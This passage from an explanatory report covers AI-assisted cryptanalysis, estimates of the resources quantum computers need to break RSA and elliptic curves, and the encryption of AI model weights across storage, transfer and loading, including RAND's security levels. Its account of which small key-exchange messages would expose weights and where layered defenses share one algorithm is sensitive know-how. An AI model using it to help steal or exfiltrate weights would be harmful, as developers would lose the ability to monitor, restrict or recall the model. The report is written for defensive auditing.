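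Both attacks run from start to finish, so Anthropic could check them against random keys. Neither threatens the full cipher. Anthropic also found gains of less than tenfold against the Salsa20 cipher and two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon. A tenfold gain removes a little over three bits of security.

Green expects ciphers to hold up better than public-key schemes. A cipher's designers can keep adding messy operations until no structure remains for an attacker to exploit. A public-key scheme needs a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. People have found only a handful of these functions, and relatively few specialists have studied each one. On this view, the fourth case, in which a cipher or hash function fails, remains the least likely, and the first three deserve most of an auditor's time.

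### How far the ability extends

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture than a few chosen successes. It collects 191 real cryptographic schemes, most of them losing entries from four NIST competitions. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. For each scheme, the AI system receives the source code and has to write a program that breaks it. A separate program holds the secret key, answers only the queries a real attacker could make, and reruns the attack with fresh random values, so a model can't score with a persuasive argument alone.

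Of the 191 schemes, 49 already had known practical attacks. The five models tested each broke between 32 and 42 of these, with Claude Mythos 5 breaking the most and GLM-5.2 the fewest. Anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights, so access controls at the large American companies would not stop people from using a model with this ability. The models may have remembered some of the published attacks, but Fluri and colleagues read the records of successful attempts and found many cases in which a model had taken a different approach from the published one.

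The other 142 schemes had no known practical attack. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme, and Mythos 5 found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a post-quantum candidate. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had noticed either flaw before.

The models also broke between 24 and 61 deliberately weakened versions of these schemes. These counts are less reliable, because an AI model helped produce many of the weakened versions and sometimes accidentally introduced flaws that the tested models exploited. The models are still far from solving the benchmark's problems on shortened versions of well-studied ciphers, including seven-round AES.

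These scores date from July 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The exact numbers are less useful to an auditor than the fact that the models did best against designs few people had studied. An obscure or home-made algorithm in an inventory therefore deserves much more suspicion than AES does.

The McEliece scheme relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, which makes it a possible fallback if lattice schemes fail. Saarinen used an attack that came out of AI experiments to recover five keys from a public set of McEliece challenges, three of them in a few minutes each on a laptop. The hardest challenge solved by the contest's May 2024 deadline had a difficulty rating of 83, and the newly solved ones are rated from 129 to 252. However, the ratings measure only how hard a challenge is for a crude search, and the attack works well against particular parameters. Saarinen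 does not present it as a break of Classic McEliece, the version that became an international standard in 2026.

### Factoring records, a refuted hypothesis and an old suspicion

AI can also reduce the resources needed to run a known attack. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reported that this record was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Anyone can check such a result by multiplying the two factors.

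For both records, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used machines that would otherwise have sat idle. Neither record involved new mathematics. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of these processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. An auditor should treat any remaining key of that size as broken. NIST's key-management standard rates the 2,048-bit keys in common use as 32 bits stronger, which makes them about four billion times harder to break.

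In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Most theorists had assumed this hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. A computer checked the refutation line by line, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

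Many theoretical results assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support. The effect on deployed cryptography is much smaller. The hypothesis described how difficulty increases as puzzles grow without limit, while a security level estimates how much computation the best known attack needs for keys of a particular size. Engineers did not derive the levels for RSA, elliptic curves or the lattice standards from the hypothesis. A month after the refutation, both CIRG and the NSA were still recommending the move to post-quantum cryptography. Auditors do need to recheck any safety argument that cites a proof of hardness, including the proofs about the limits of filtering and auditing, to see whether the proof assumed the hypothesis.

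Another result that month raised confidence in an existing standard. The NIST elliptic curves depend on "seed" numbers that the NSA supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that an internal model had taken less than half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

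This makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, but it does not protect against an unintended weakness. By December, the NSA was telling operators to look for every elliptic curve in their systems except the two larger ones.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

Green argued in July that AI had become good at cryptanalysis at a fortunate time. Engineers were already replacing RSA and elliptic curves, so attacks on the old schemes would hit systems due for retirement, and attacks on the new ones would come while engineers could still change their plans. Green added that this holds only if AI does not undermine all the available hard problems at once. Four months later, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main replacements.

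An internal research version of Claude found the results reported in four cryptography papers. One describes a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems, and Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the other three support the security of lattice schemes. The papers were less alarming than the rumours that had circulated for two weeks beforehand, which included false claims that someone had broken RSA. Anthropic published the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and AI models compared the formal statements with the papers.

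The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a large quantum computer, even against the lowest security level of the new standards. Older attacks need far fewer, so nobody would have a reason to use the new one as it stands.

The result still matters to theorists because the attack is quasi-polynomial, so longer keys slow it down far less than they slow an exponential attack. For example, raising n from 1,024 to 2,048 increases the work of a hypothetical attack that takes 2^n steps from 2^1024 to 2^2048 steps. If the attack instead takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the work increases only from 2^100 to 2^121. The actual attack needs vastly more steps than the second formula gives, but if someone reduced that number, longer keys would offer much less protection than designers had expected.

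The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which saw the results two weeks before publication, found no improvement in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice scheme or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. It counts the papers as meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. Matishak and Martin (2026), in the news report *Feds*, quote Anthropic as saying that its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". These conclusions are compatible because the attack exploits the repeating pattern that keeps keys small in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which makes schemes without that pattern look better by comparison.

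CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than this attack requires. It advises adopters to choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes that use different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. It also urges standards bodies to approve a wider range of designs, including less efficient ones.

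Valsorda finds the papers somewhat reassuring because they show that AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best attack they found. That inference was slightly risky at the time, because a company that found a more serious attack might not have published it, and the companies were in fact withholding other findings. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that those findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Green's condition therefore still holds, although the replacements have less theoretical support than they had in July.

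### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some of today's cryptography. They said the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA published its advisory the same day. At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers that had appeared two days earlier.

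The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI issued on 5 December made clear that the agencies had meant other findings, unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* article of 7 December whose sources said the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. The table separates what the companies and governments have confirmed from what journalists have reported and what outside experts have inferred.

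| Claim | Status | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Confirmed | Anthropic and OpenAI; the three US agencies; UK officials |
| The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, not in faulty code | Confirmed | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and the lattice papers are unrelated | Confirmed | Anthropic and OpenAI |
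| The weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography | Reported | *New York Times* sources, through Tangermann |
| An attacker would not need a quantum computer | Reported; also inferred | The same sources; Valsorda |
| Anthropic knew by October, and OpenAI reproduced the finding in November | Reported | The same sources |
| The affected curves are the 256-bit family | Inferred | Valsorda |
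| RSA and P-384 are unaffected | Inferred, with less confidence | Valsorda |
| How many bits of security the curves lost, and what an attack would cost | Not public | |

The reported dates don't quite match the companies' own account. According to the joint statement, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses "separately", but the newspaper's sources describe OpenAI replicating something Anthropic already had. Both could be true if OpenAI knew only that a weakness existed and then found it unaided. That would matter for estimating how soon a third group might succeed, because it is now public knowledge that a weakness exists.

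### Do the clues point to the 256-bit curves?

Valsorda reached this conclusion on 2 December, before the companies' statement or the press reports, mainly by comparing the NSA's advisory with the agency's usual recommendations. The later evidence supports some of the argument's premises better than others.

Valsorda first argues that the attack is classical, because the agencies attributed the news to AI companies and mentioned no advance in building quantum computers. A new quantum algorithm alone would not seriously threaten systems in use today, because nobody has a machine that could run it. The newspaper's sources later also said the attack was classical, and this premise now looks solid.

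The attack almost certainly also affects one of the older public-key schemes. Valsorda inferred this from the agencies' advice, and the companies' statement strongly supports it. The companies say that the post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses and that moving to them addresses the problem. These standards replace RSA, elliptic curves and finite-field Diffie–Hellman. A company that moved to ML-KEM would still use AES, so the advice would make little sense if AES were the problem.

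Valsorda relies on a list in the advisory to identify particular curves. The advisory tells operators to record which algorithms they use and to check particularly for any that the NSA does not approve. Its examples include every elliptic curve other than P-384 and P-521 when used for key exchange or standard signatures, which covers P-256 without naming it. The list also includes EdDSA, the signature family that contains Ed25519, and X25519 uses essentially the same curve. Another entry is pairing-based cryptography, a specialised technique that mostly uses curves of about the same size. The remaining examples have nearly vanished from the internet, so the 256-bit curves are the main items on the list still in wide use.

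RSA is not on the list, and the advisory suggests 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root keys that operators can't yet move to a post-quantum scheme. Valsorda reasons that the NSA would not recommend either, even temporarily, if it knew of a practical attack on it.

Hurst, writing the same day, doubted the step that relies on the list, since the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys. Matishak and Martin likewise note that the new guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that the government does not currently approve any of them for national security systems. This is a good objection, because if the list would have been the same either way, it isn't evidence of which curves are vulnerable.

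The advisory also accepts the common hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM, which is harder to explain as a repeat of old policy because the NSA had previously opposed hybrids. Valsorda reads this as a sign of hurry, since that hybrid is the quickest post-quantum option to deploy. The change gives little evidence about which algorithm has failed, because ML-KEM would protect the connection even if X25519 were completely broken.

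The other detail is a footnote that allows 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment requires it. By the usual ratings, that key has 112 bits of security and P-256 has 128. If those ratings still held, an operator who couldn't use P-384 would be safer with P-256 than with RSA, yet the advisory doesn't make a similar exception for P-256. The footnote fits Valsorda's reading rather well, but it also has an innocent explanation, since some old equipment supports only RSA.

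The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reached a similar view in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He infers that some curves are no longer strong enough, and that AI has probably made no progress on factoring, since RSA remains acceptable. His reading and Valsorda's should not count as independent evidence, because Bellovin relies on Valsorda's analysis of the advisory, which he praises as the best available.

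The reported phrase "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography is separate evidence for Valsorda's view, since the 256-bit curves are the weaker of the two sizes in common use. However, the phrase comes from unnamed sources, and a journalist might also use it for a smaller or more specialised curve. There is now strong evidence that elliptic curves are affected, and good evidence that the 256-bit family is. No company or government has confirmed the latter, but an auditor should plan as though it were true.

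Nobody outside a small group knows how serious the weakness is. Valsorda suggests that the words "immediate and widespread" may have been chosen carefully to mean that the attack already works but costs so much that few organisations could run it. UK officials went further and said there was "no immediate threat". None of these statements quantifies the weakness in bits, so an auditor can't estimate how long P-256 would hold against a well-funded attacker.

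Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave broader advice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him confirming that Cloudflare had received a briefing and adding: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." Prince may know that the problem extends beyond the smaller curves. The remark could equally be ordinary migration advice, since a quantum computer would break both schemes and a company gains little by replacing one with the other. Valsorda has contingency plans in case attacks on RSA appear or attacks on elliptic curves improve. An auditor can prepare too, by treating the first failure case as a present risk to any measure that uses a 256-bit curve and by asking, for every proposed move to RSA or P-384, how quickly the owner could move again.

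## What quantum computers could break, and how close they are

RSA and P-384 may offer temporary protection from the reported weakness in the smaller elliptic curves, but in the second failure case, a large enough quantum computer would break them too. When that could happen depends on how large a machine the attack needs and how quickly engineers can build one. Researchers keep lowering their theoretical estimates of the required size.

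### Physical and logical qubits

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Physical qubits, the ones in the hardware, are unreliable. Most estimates assume that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, which is close to what Google's best chips achieve. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes billions of operations, so a machine that didn't correct its errors would fail almost at once.

Error correction spreads one reliable "logical" qubit across many physical ones. The machine repeatedly runs checks on groups of qubits, which reveal errors without disturbing the stored data, and an ordinary computer works out how to correct them. This helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. Above it, extra qubits introduce errors faster than the code can remove them. In December 2024, Google announced that its 105-qubit Willow chip had operated below the threshold. Mothukuri and Parizi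 regard this as an answer to a long-standing worry about whether large machines were possible.

The usual error-correction method, the surface code, arranges qubits on a flat grid and connects each one only to its neighbours. According to *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), it needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit, where a larger d means better protection. At d = 25, one logical qubit takes 1,249 physical ones.

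A longer computation has more chances to fail, so it needs a larger code distance, d. The size of the machine therefore depends on the number of steps as well as the number of logical qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack on 256-bit curves that needs only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive logic steps. Protecting such a long run from errors would take a very large number of physical qubits.

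### How far the estimates have fallen

In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week, without assuming better hardware. Much of the reduction came from a new way of doing the arithmetic, which cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400.

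Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimated that breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and about 20 minutes. The best earlier estimate was about 9 million qubits. The team withheld its design to avoid helping attackers, and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) notes that an independent, fully public design with similar resource requirements appeared only about three months later.

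Other estimates from 2026 assume different hardware. Webster and colleagues, at the company Iceberg Quantum, use codes that fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones but need connections between distant physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a machine that holds individual atoms in laser beams and moves them so that any two can interact. One of the paper's codes stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 atoms, not counting the atoms that check for errors.

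*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) relies on "cat" qubits, which make one of the two main types of error very rare. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) summarises a design from the company IonQ that uses trapped ions. The most recent RSA estimate, in Sharma and Lau's *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), again uses Gidney's hardware assumptions.

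| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Main hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors, a round of checks every microsecond |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| RSA-2048 | Sharma and Lau, 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Same |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Same errors and speed, longer connections |
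| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, a round of checks every millisecond, many operations at once |
| RSA-2048 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with very rare bit flips |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, as above |
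| 256-bit curve | IonQ, 2026 | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | Trapped ions, 0.01% errors |

Under Gidney's hardware assumptions, the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has hardly changed since 2025. Gidney saw no way to cut it by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions. Sharma and Lau's method mainly saves time, but not much, since by their accounting Gidney's would take 3.1 days. Their method could finish in 16 hours, but would need 3.2 million qubits to do so.

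The lower figures in the table require fewer qubits but better ones. Babbush and colleagues object that the design by Webster and colleagues connects each qubit to ten others, which is harder than anything engineers have demonstrated on superconducting chips, and that its error-correcting codes lack efficient methods for working out how to correct errors. They consider a flat grid of half a million qubits more feasible. Google builds machines of that kind, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objections are specific and easy to check. The cat-qubit estimate is also sensitive to the assumed rate of bit flips, and roughly doubles to 45,000 qubits if they occur about once an hour.

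Very small machines would also be slow. Cain and colleagues estimate that a machine with about 12,000 atoms would take 264 days to break one 256-bit key. Sharma and Lau project that breaking RSA-2048 on a similar machine would take at least 25 years.

### Why elliptic curves would fall no later than RSA

The short keys that make elliptic curves efficient also make them easier to break with Shor's algorithm. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 uses about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, while Babbush and colleagues' attack on a 256-bit curve uses 1,200 and 90 million. The machines are roughly similar in size, but the attack on the curve takes about 70 times fewer steps. A machine that could factor RSA-2048 could therefore almost certainly break a 256-bit curve, and in less time. Babbush and colleagues studied the curve that Bitcoin uses, and Cain and colleagues applied the same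 circuits to P-256.

The estimates also show that longer keys would help little. Babbush and colleagues give a rule of about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, so attacking P-384 would take about 1,730. Żarski and colleagues list 2,043 for RSA-3072. Each figure is roughly 50% higher than the one for the smaller key. An auditor should therefore treat P-384 and RSA-3072, which the NSA still allows for some root keys, as protection against the newly reported weakness only.

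An attack on AES-128 would need about 2,950 logical qubits, only twice as many as an attack on RSA-2048, but it is still impractical because Grover's search would take too long. The theoretical attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA that Eddy (2026) covers in *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* is even less practical.

The speed of the first machine will determine which keys are worth attacking. Babbush and colleagues expect superconducting, photonic and silicon machines to run 100 to 1,000 times faster than those based on atoms or ions. Each session has its own key, so an attacker with recorded traffic has to break the sessions one by one. One machine could open about 26,000 sessions a year at 20 minutes each, but only 36 at ten days each. The owner of a slow machine would probably use it on root keys and a few recordings already known to be valuable, such as a transfer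 of model weights.

### The machines of 2026

Qubit counts are a poor way to compare today's machines with these targets, because a large chip with high error rates can do less than a small, accurate one. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a test that ran random computations of increasing size on four leading machines to find the largest that each could complete reliably. The paper also expresses the size of Gidney's attack in the same units.

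| Machine | Qubits | Largest reliable computation (operations) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105, superconducting | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156, superconducting | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56, trapped ions | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1 | 98, trapped ions | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios-1 with error correction | 4 logical | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed for RSA-2048 in five days | About 1,400 logical | 250 million | 5,700 |

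The best machine falls short by a factor of more than 100,000. Speed is much less of a problem, because the superconducting machines are already fast enough.

Error correction cut Helios-1's score on this test from 1,504 to 40. Proctor and colleagues tried up to eight logical qubits and scored highest with four. They used a simple code that needs seven physical qubits for each logical one, so a better code might raise the score, and their own refinements raised it from 24 to 40 on the same hardware. Even so, the result shows that a working error-corrected computer is still far from one that could threaten RSA.

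Improving raw accuracy alone won't be enough to reach the target. If the uncorrected scores kept doubling at their historical rate, every 1.4 years for Quantinuum and every 2.1 years for IBM, they would reach it between 2050 and 2070, but Proctor and colleagues expect that growth to level off first. An earlier date therefore depends on error correction starting to remove more errors than it adds.

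Using atoms as qubits may be a quicker way to build large quantum computers. Cain and colleagues report that experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, though without computing on them, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500. Accurate operations between pairs of atoms need intense laser light, so they have only worked so far across regions of a few hundred atoms. The estimates also assume a round of error checks every millisecond, whereas rounds in recent experiments took several milliseconds. Many of the researchers behind this work belong to Oratomic, a company with a stake in the approach, but they are open about how much engineering remains.

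### What AI has contributed

AI has helped lower the estimates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest evidence, a public contest in which more than 100 people used off-the-shelf AI agents to try to improve the most computationally demanding step of the attack on Bitcoin's curve. An automatic checker tested each entry and scored it by multiplying its logical qubits by its Toffoli gates, so lower scores were better. By 26 July, the best score had fallen by 86%.

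That figure exaggerates the advance, because the starting circuit was well behind the best published work. The winning score was about half of Google's. This is a better comparison but still a generous one, because the contest supplied one of the inputs in advance. A version that fits into the full attack scored only about a third below Google's. The two groups also counted resources differently. Long and colleagues say the agents complemented human judgement rather than replacing it.

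Sharma and Lau describe similar work on RSA by Li and colleagues, who used a language model to guide a search and found circuits for breaking RSA-2048 with fewer than a billion Toffoli gates. Fewer gates don't always mean a faster attack, since the circuit may need more qubits or spend more time idle. Babbush and colleagues add that AI has sped up the search for better error-correcting codes, which could matter more because the code largely determines the number of physical qubits. All these gains are in design, and a quantum computer that can run the attack still has to be built.

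### When a machine might arrive

Long and colleagues cite an analysis that puts the first break of a 256-bit curve between 2027 and 2033 under stated hardware assumptions. Gidney, writing in 2025, did not expect a machine able to factor RSA-2048 by 2030. In a 2024 Global Risk Institute survey of 47 experts, reported by Mothukuri and Parizi, the estimated chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer by 2034 was 34%, up from 17% in the 2022 survey. The experts answered before Gidney's reduction and all the 2026 estimates, so the figure is probably too low now, although some experts may have allowed for such progress. Government deadlines, mostly between 2030 and 2035, are policy targets, not forecasts.

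Sceptics can point to two decades of delays, and Mothukuri and Parizi expect that connecting, cooling and controlling components could cause more. The estimates also assume better hardware than anyone has. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's grid contains no defective qubits. According to *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026), using the error rates that superconducting machines have achieved raises the typical estimate of the resources needed to break RSA-2048 to several times the usual figure, with a plausible range that spans a factor of about 40.

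The usual reply is that the number of physical qubits needed for such attacks keeps falling. Cain and colleagues calculate that it has dropped by a factor of about 100,000 in twenty years. A forecast that assumes this number stays fixed will tend to give too late a date.

Much of the disagreement is about error-correcting codes. Mothukuri and Parizi note that several companies plan machines with at least 100,000 physical qubits by the early 2030s. At 250 to 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, 100,000 physical qubits would provide only 100 to 400 logical ones, too few for any of the attacks in the table. With the codes that Webster and colleagues propose, 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048. The date therefore depends heavily on whether engineers can build the longer connections those codes need, and on whether the companies keep to their plans. On this evidence, a machine that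 can break RSA-2048 looks unlikely before 2030, but likely enough in the early or middle 2030s that an auditor has to plan for it.

There may be little public warning before a quantum computer can break 256-bit elliptic curves. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress comes in jumps, as engineers overcome particular obstacles, and that the leading teams will probably publish less as they get closer. A team that could break a 32-bit curve might soon be able to break a 256-bit one. Babbush and colleagues would treat a public demonstration at 32 bits as "a potential signal that PQC adoption has already failed". An auditor who wants an earlier sign could watch for a machine that scores higher with error correction than without it on a test like the one Proctor and colleagues ran. After that, adding qubits should allow longer computations.

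## Keeping model weights secret

Decrypting a recorded transfer of model weights could be worth days of a quantum computer's time, because a thief who has the weights can run the model outside the developer's control. A company that serves a model from its own machines can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and it can't recall the copy. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, contrasts theft with clever prompting, which can produce unsafe behaviour for a while but doesn't give anyone a fully unconstrained copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves have none of the reputational, legal or commercial reasons that lead developers to deploy a model safely.

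Running a stolen model costs very little compared with training one. A report on securing weights (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of generating text at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

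According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND knows of one model, and possibly a second, that leaked permanently while ranked among the best available.

### From storage to use

AI companies publish little about how they encrypt weights. The arrangement described here is typical for large, valuable files, but an auditor should expect each company's version to differ.

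The company encrypts the stored weights with AES-256 under a data key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a master key that stays inside a key management system, and stores the wrapped key beside the file. The company can replace the master key without re-encrypting terabytes of weights. If the master key is also an AES key, protecting the stored weights needs no public-key cryptography. Some systems instead wrap the data key under an RSA or elliptic-curve public key, which lets one machine protect a key for another without first sharing a secret. Anyone who later breaks that public key can recover the data key and decrypt the weights.

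*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a version for small devices. The device derives the model's key from an AES key that only a protected part of the processor can read. It encrypts the model with authenticated encryption, which detects changes to the encrypted file. Without this protection, an attacker might flip bits in the file and learn about the weights from changes in the model's output. The design still relies on a digital signature to check that the program handling the weights is genuine.

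To transfer the weights, two data centres agree on a fresh key, using X25519, P-256 or a hybrid, and encrypt the connection with AES. If the sender leaves the stored file encrypted under its data key instead of decrypting it first, an attacker who breaks the connection's encryption still faces a second layer of AES. But the data key also has to reach the other site, and an attacker who recorded that message too may be able to remove both layers.

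When a server loads the model, it proves its identity to the key management system with a certificate or a signed token. The system checks that the server has permission, then sends it the data key over an encrypted connection. The secrecy of the whole file therefore depends on a message of less than a kilobyte, and the system sends a similar one whenever a new server needs the weights.

A server's chips need the weights unencrypted to run the model. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that serving customers exposes weights widely, because companies use rented chips and shared data centres, and the same weights stay in place for millions of requests. Some chips can encrypt memory while the model runs, but this protection depends on the attestation keys covered later.

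| Stage | What protects the weights | How the key gets there | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | AES-256 | Wrapped under an AES master key, or sometimes an RSA or elliptic-curve key | Key management system |
| Transfer | AES, with a fresh key for each connection | X25519, P-256 or a hybrid with ML-KEM | The two endpoints, until the connection closes |
| Loading | AES-256, until the server decrypts the file | Sent over an encrypted connection after the server proves its identity | Key management system, then the server |
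| Use | Access controls, and memory encryption on some chips | Depends on the chip | The server or the chip |

Copies of the file may also exist in places this table leaves out. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops, although companies are increasingly confining them to data centres. RAND lists targeting less secure extra copies as a separate way to steal a model. An auditor should therefore trace every copy, including backups, before judging the encryption on the main one.

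### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights where practical; use multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Keep all keys in a key management system; never send weights over public or unencrypted channels; log in with hardware security keys |
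| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep weights on dedicated devices; require several people to approve sensitive access; have two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Protect weights while the model runs; limit output speed in hardware; have four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the storage network completely; allow no back-up way to recover keys; have eight independent layers |

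The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a preliminary plan to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, to protect model weights from an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft would keep each set of machines with direct access to the weights inside a single building. Large transfers of weights would travel on encrypted physical media, so an attacker could not record them from a network. These restrictions could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance link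 can be made secure enough to relax them.

For other traffic between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. This protects the connection if one supplier's product has a bug or a backdoor, but not against a mathematical break of P-256 if both devices use it for key exchange. RAND's independent layers have the same problem, because eight layers that all check P-256 signatures could fail at once. An auditor should compare the algorithms in each layer before accepting that the layers are independent.

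### What the companies disclose

The safety frameworks that AI companies publish usually describe the attackers a company hopes to stop in much more detail than its encryption. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections for models that might help people make dangerous weapons. Its May 2025 report on them describes controls to protect weights from non-state attackers, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions.

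The October 2026 update of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says the company hopes and expects its current measures to keep weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but can't assure a specific level of protection against future attackers. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolated ones soon. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that its models process. The roadmap names no cipher, key exchange or key management system, and Anthropic says it removed some details to avoid informing attackers.

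Other developers also make broad commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt controls based on RAND's report "if and when" its models become proficient in certain dangerous areas. The controls should make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors". The developer's framework scored 0% for measurable containment thresholds in the evaluation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have made no public security commitments.

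These companies have a fair reason not to publish their algorithms and key locations, since the list would help a thief. But without that list, an outside reader can't check any of them against the four failure cases. A company's claim to have reached SL3 is not enough for an auditor, who needs confidential access to its inventory.

### Applying the four failure cases

The table assumes that the company encrypts the stored file with AES-256 and wraps its data key under an AES master key, except in the column on public-key wrapping.

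| Failure case | File at rest | Recorded transfer | Data key wrapped under a public key | Administrator's login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves fail | Safe | Readable if it used X25519 or P-256 alone | Exposed if the wrapping uses one of these curves | Forgeable if it relies on P-256 or Ed25519 |
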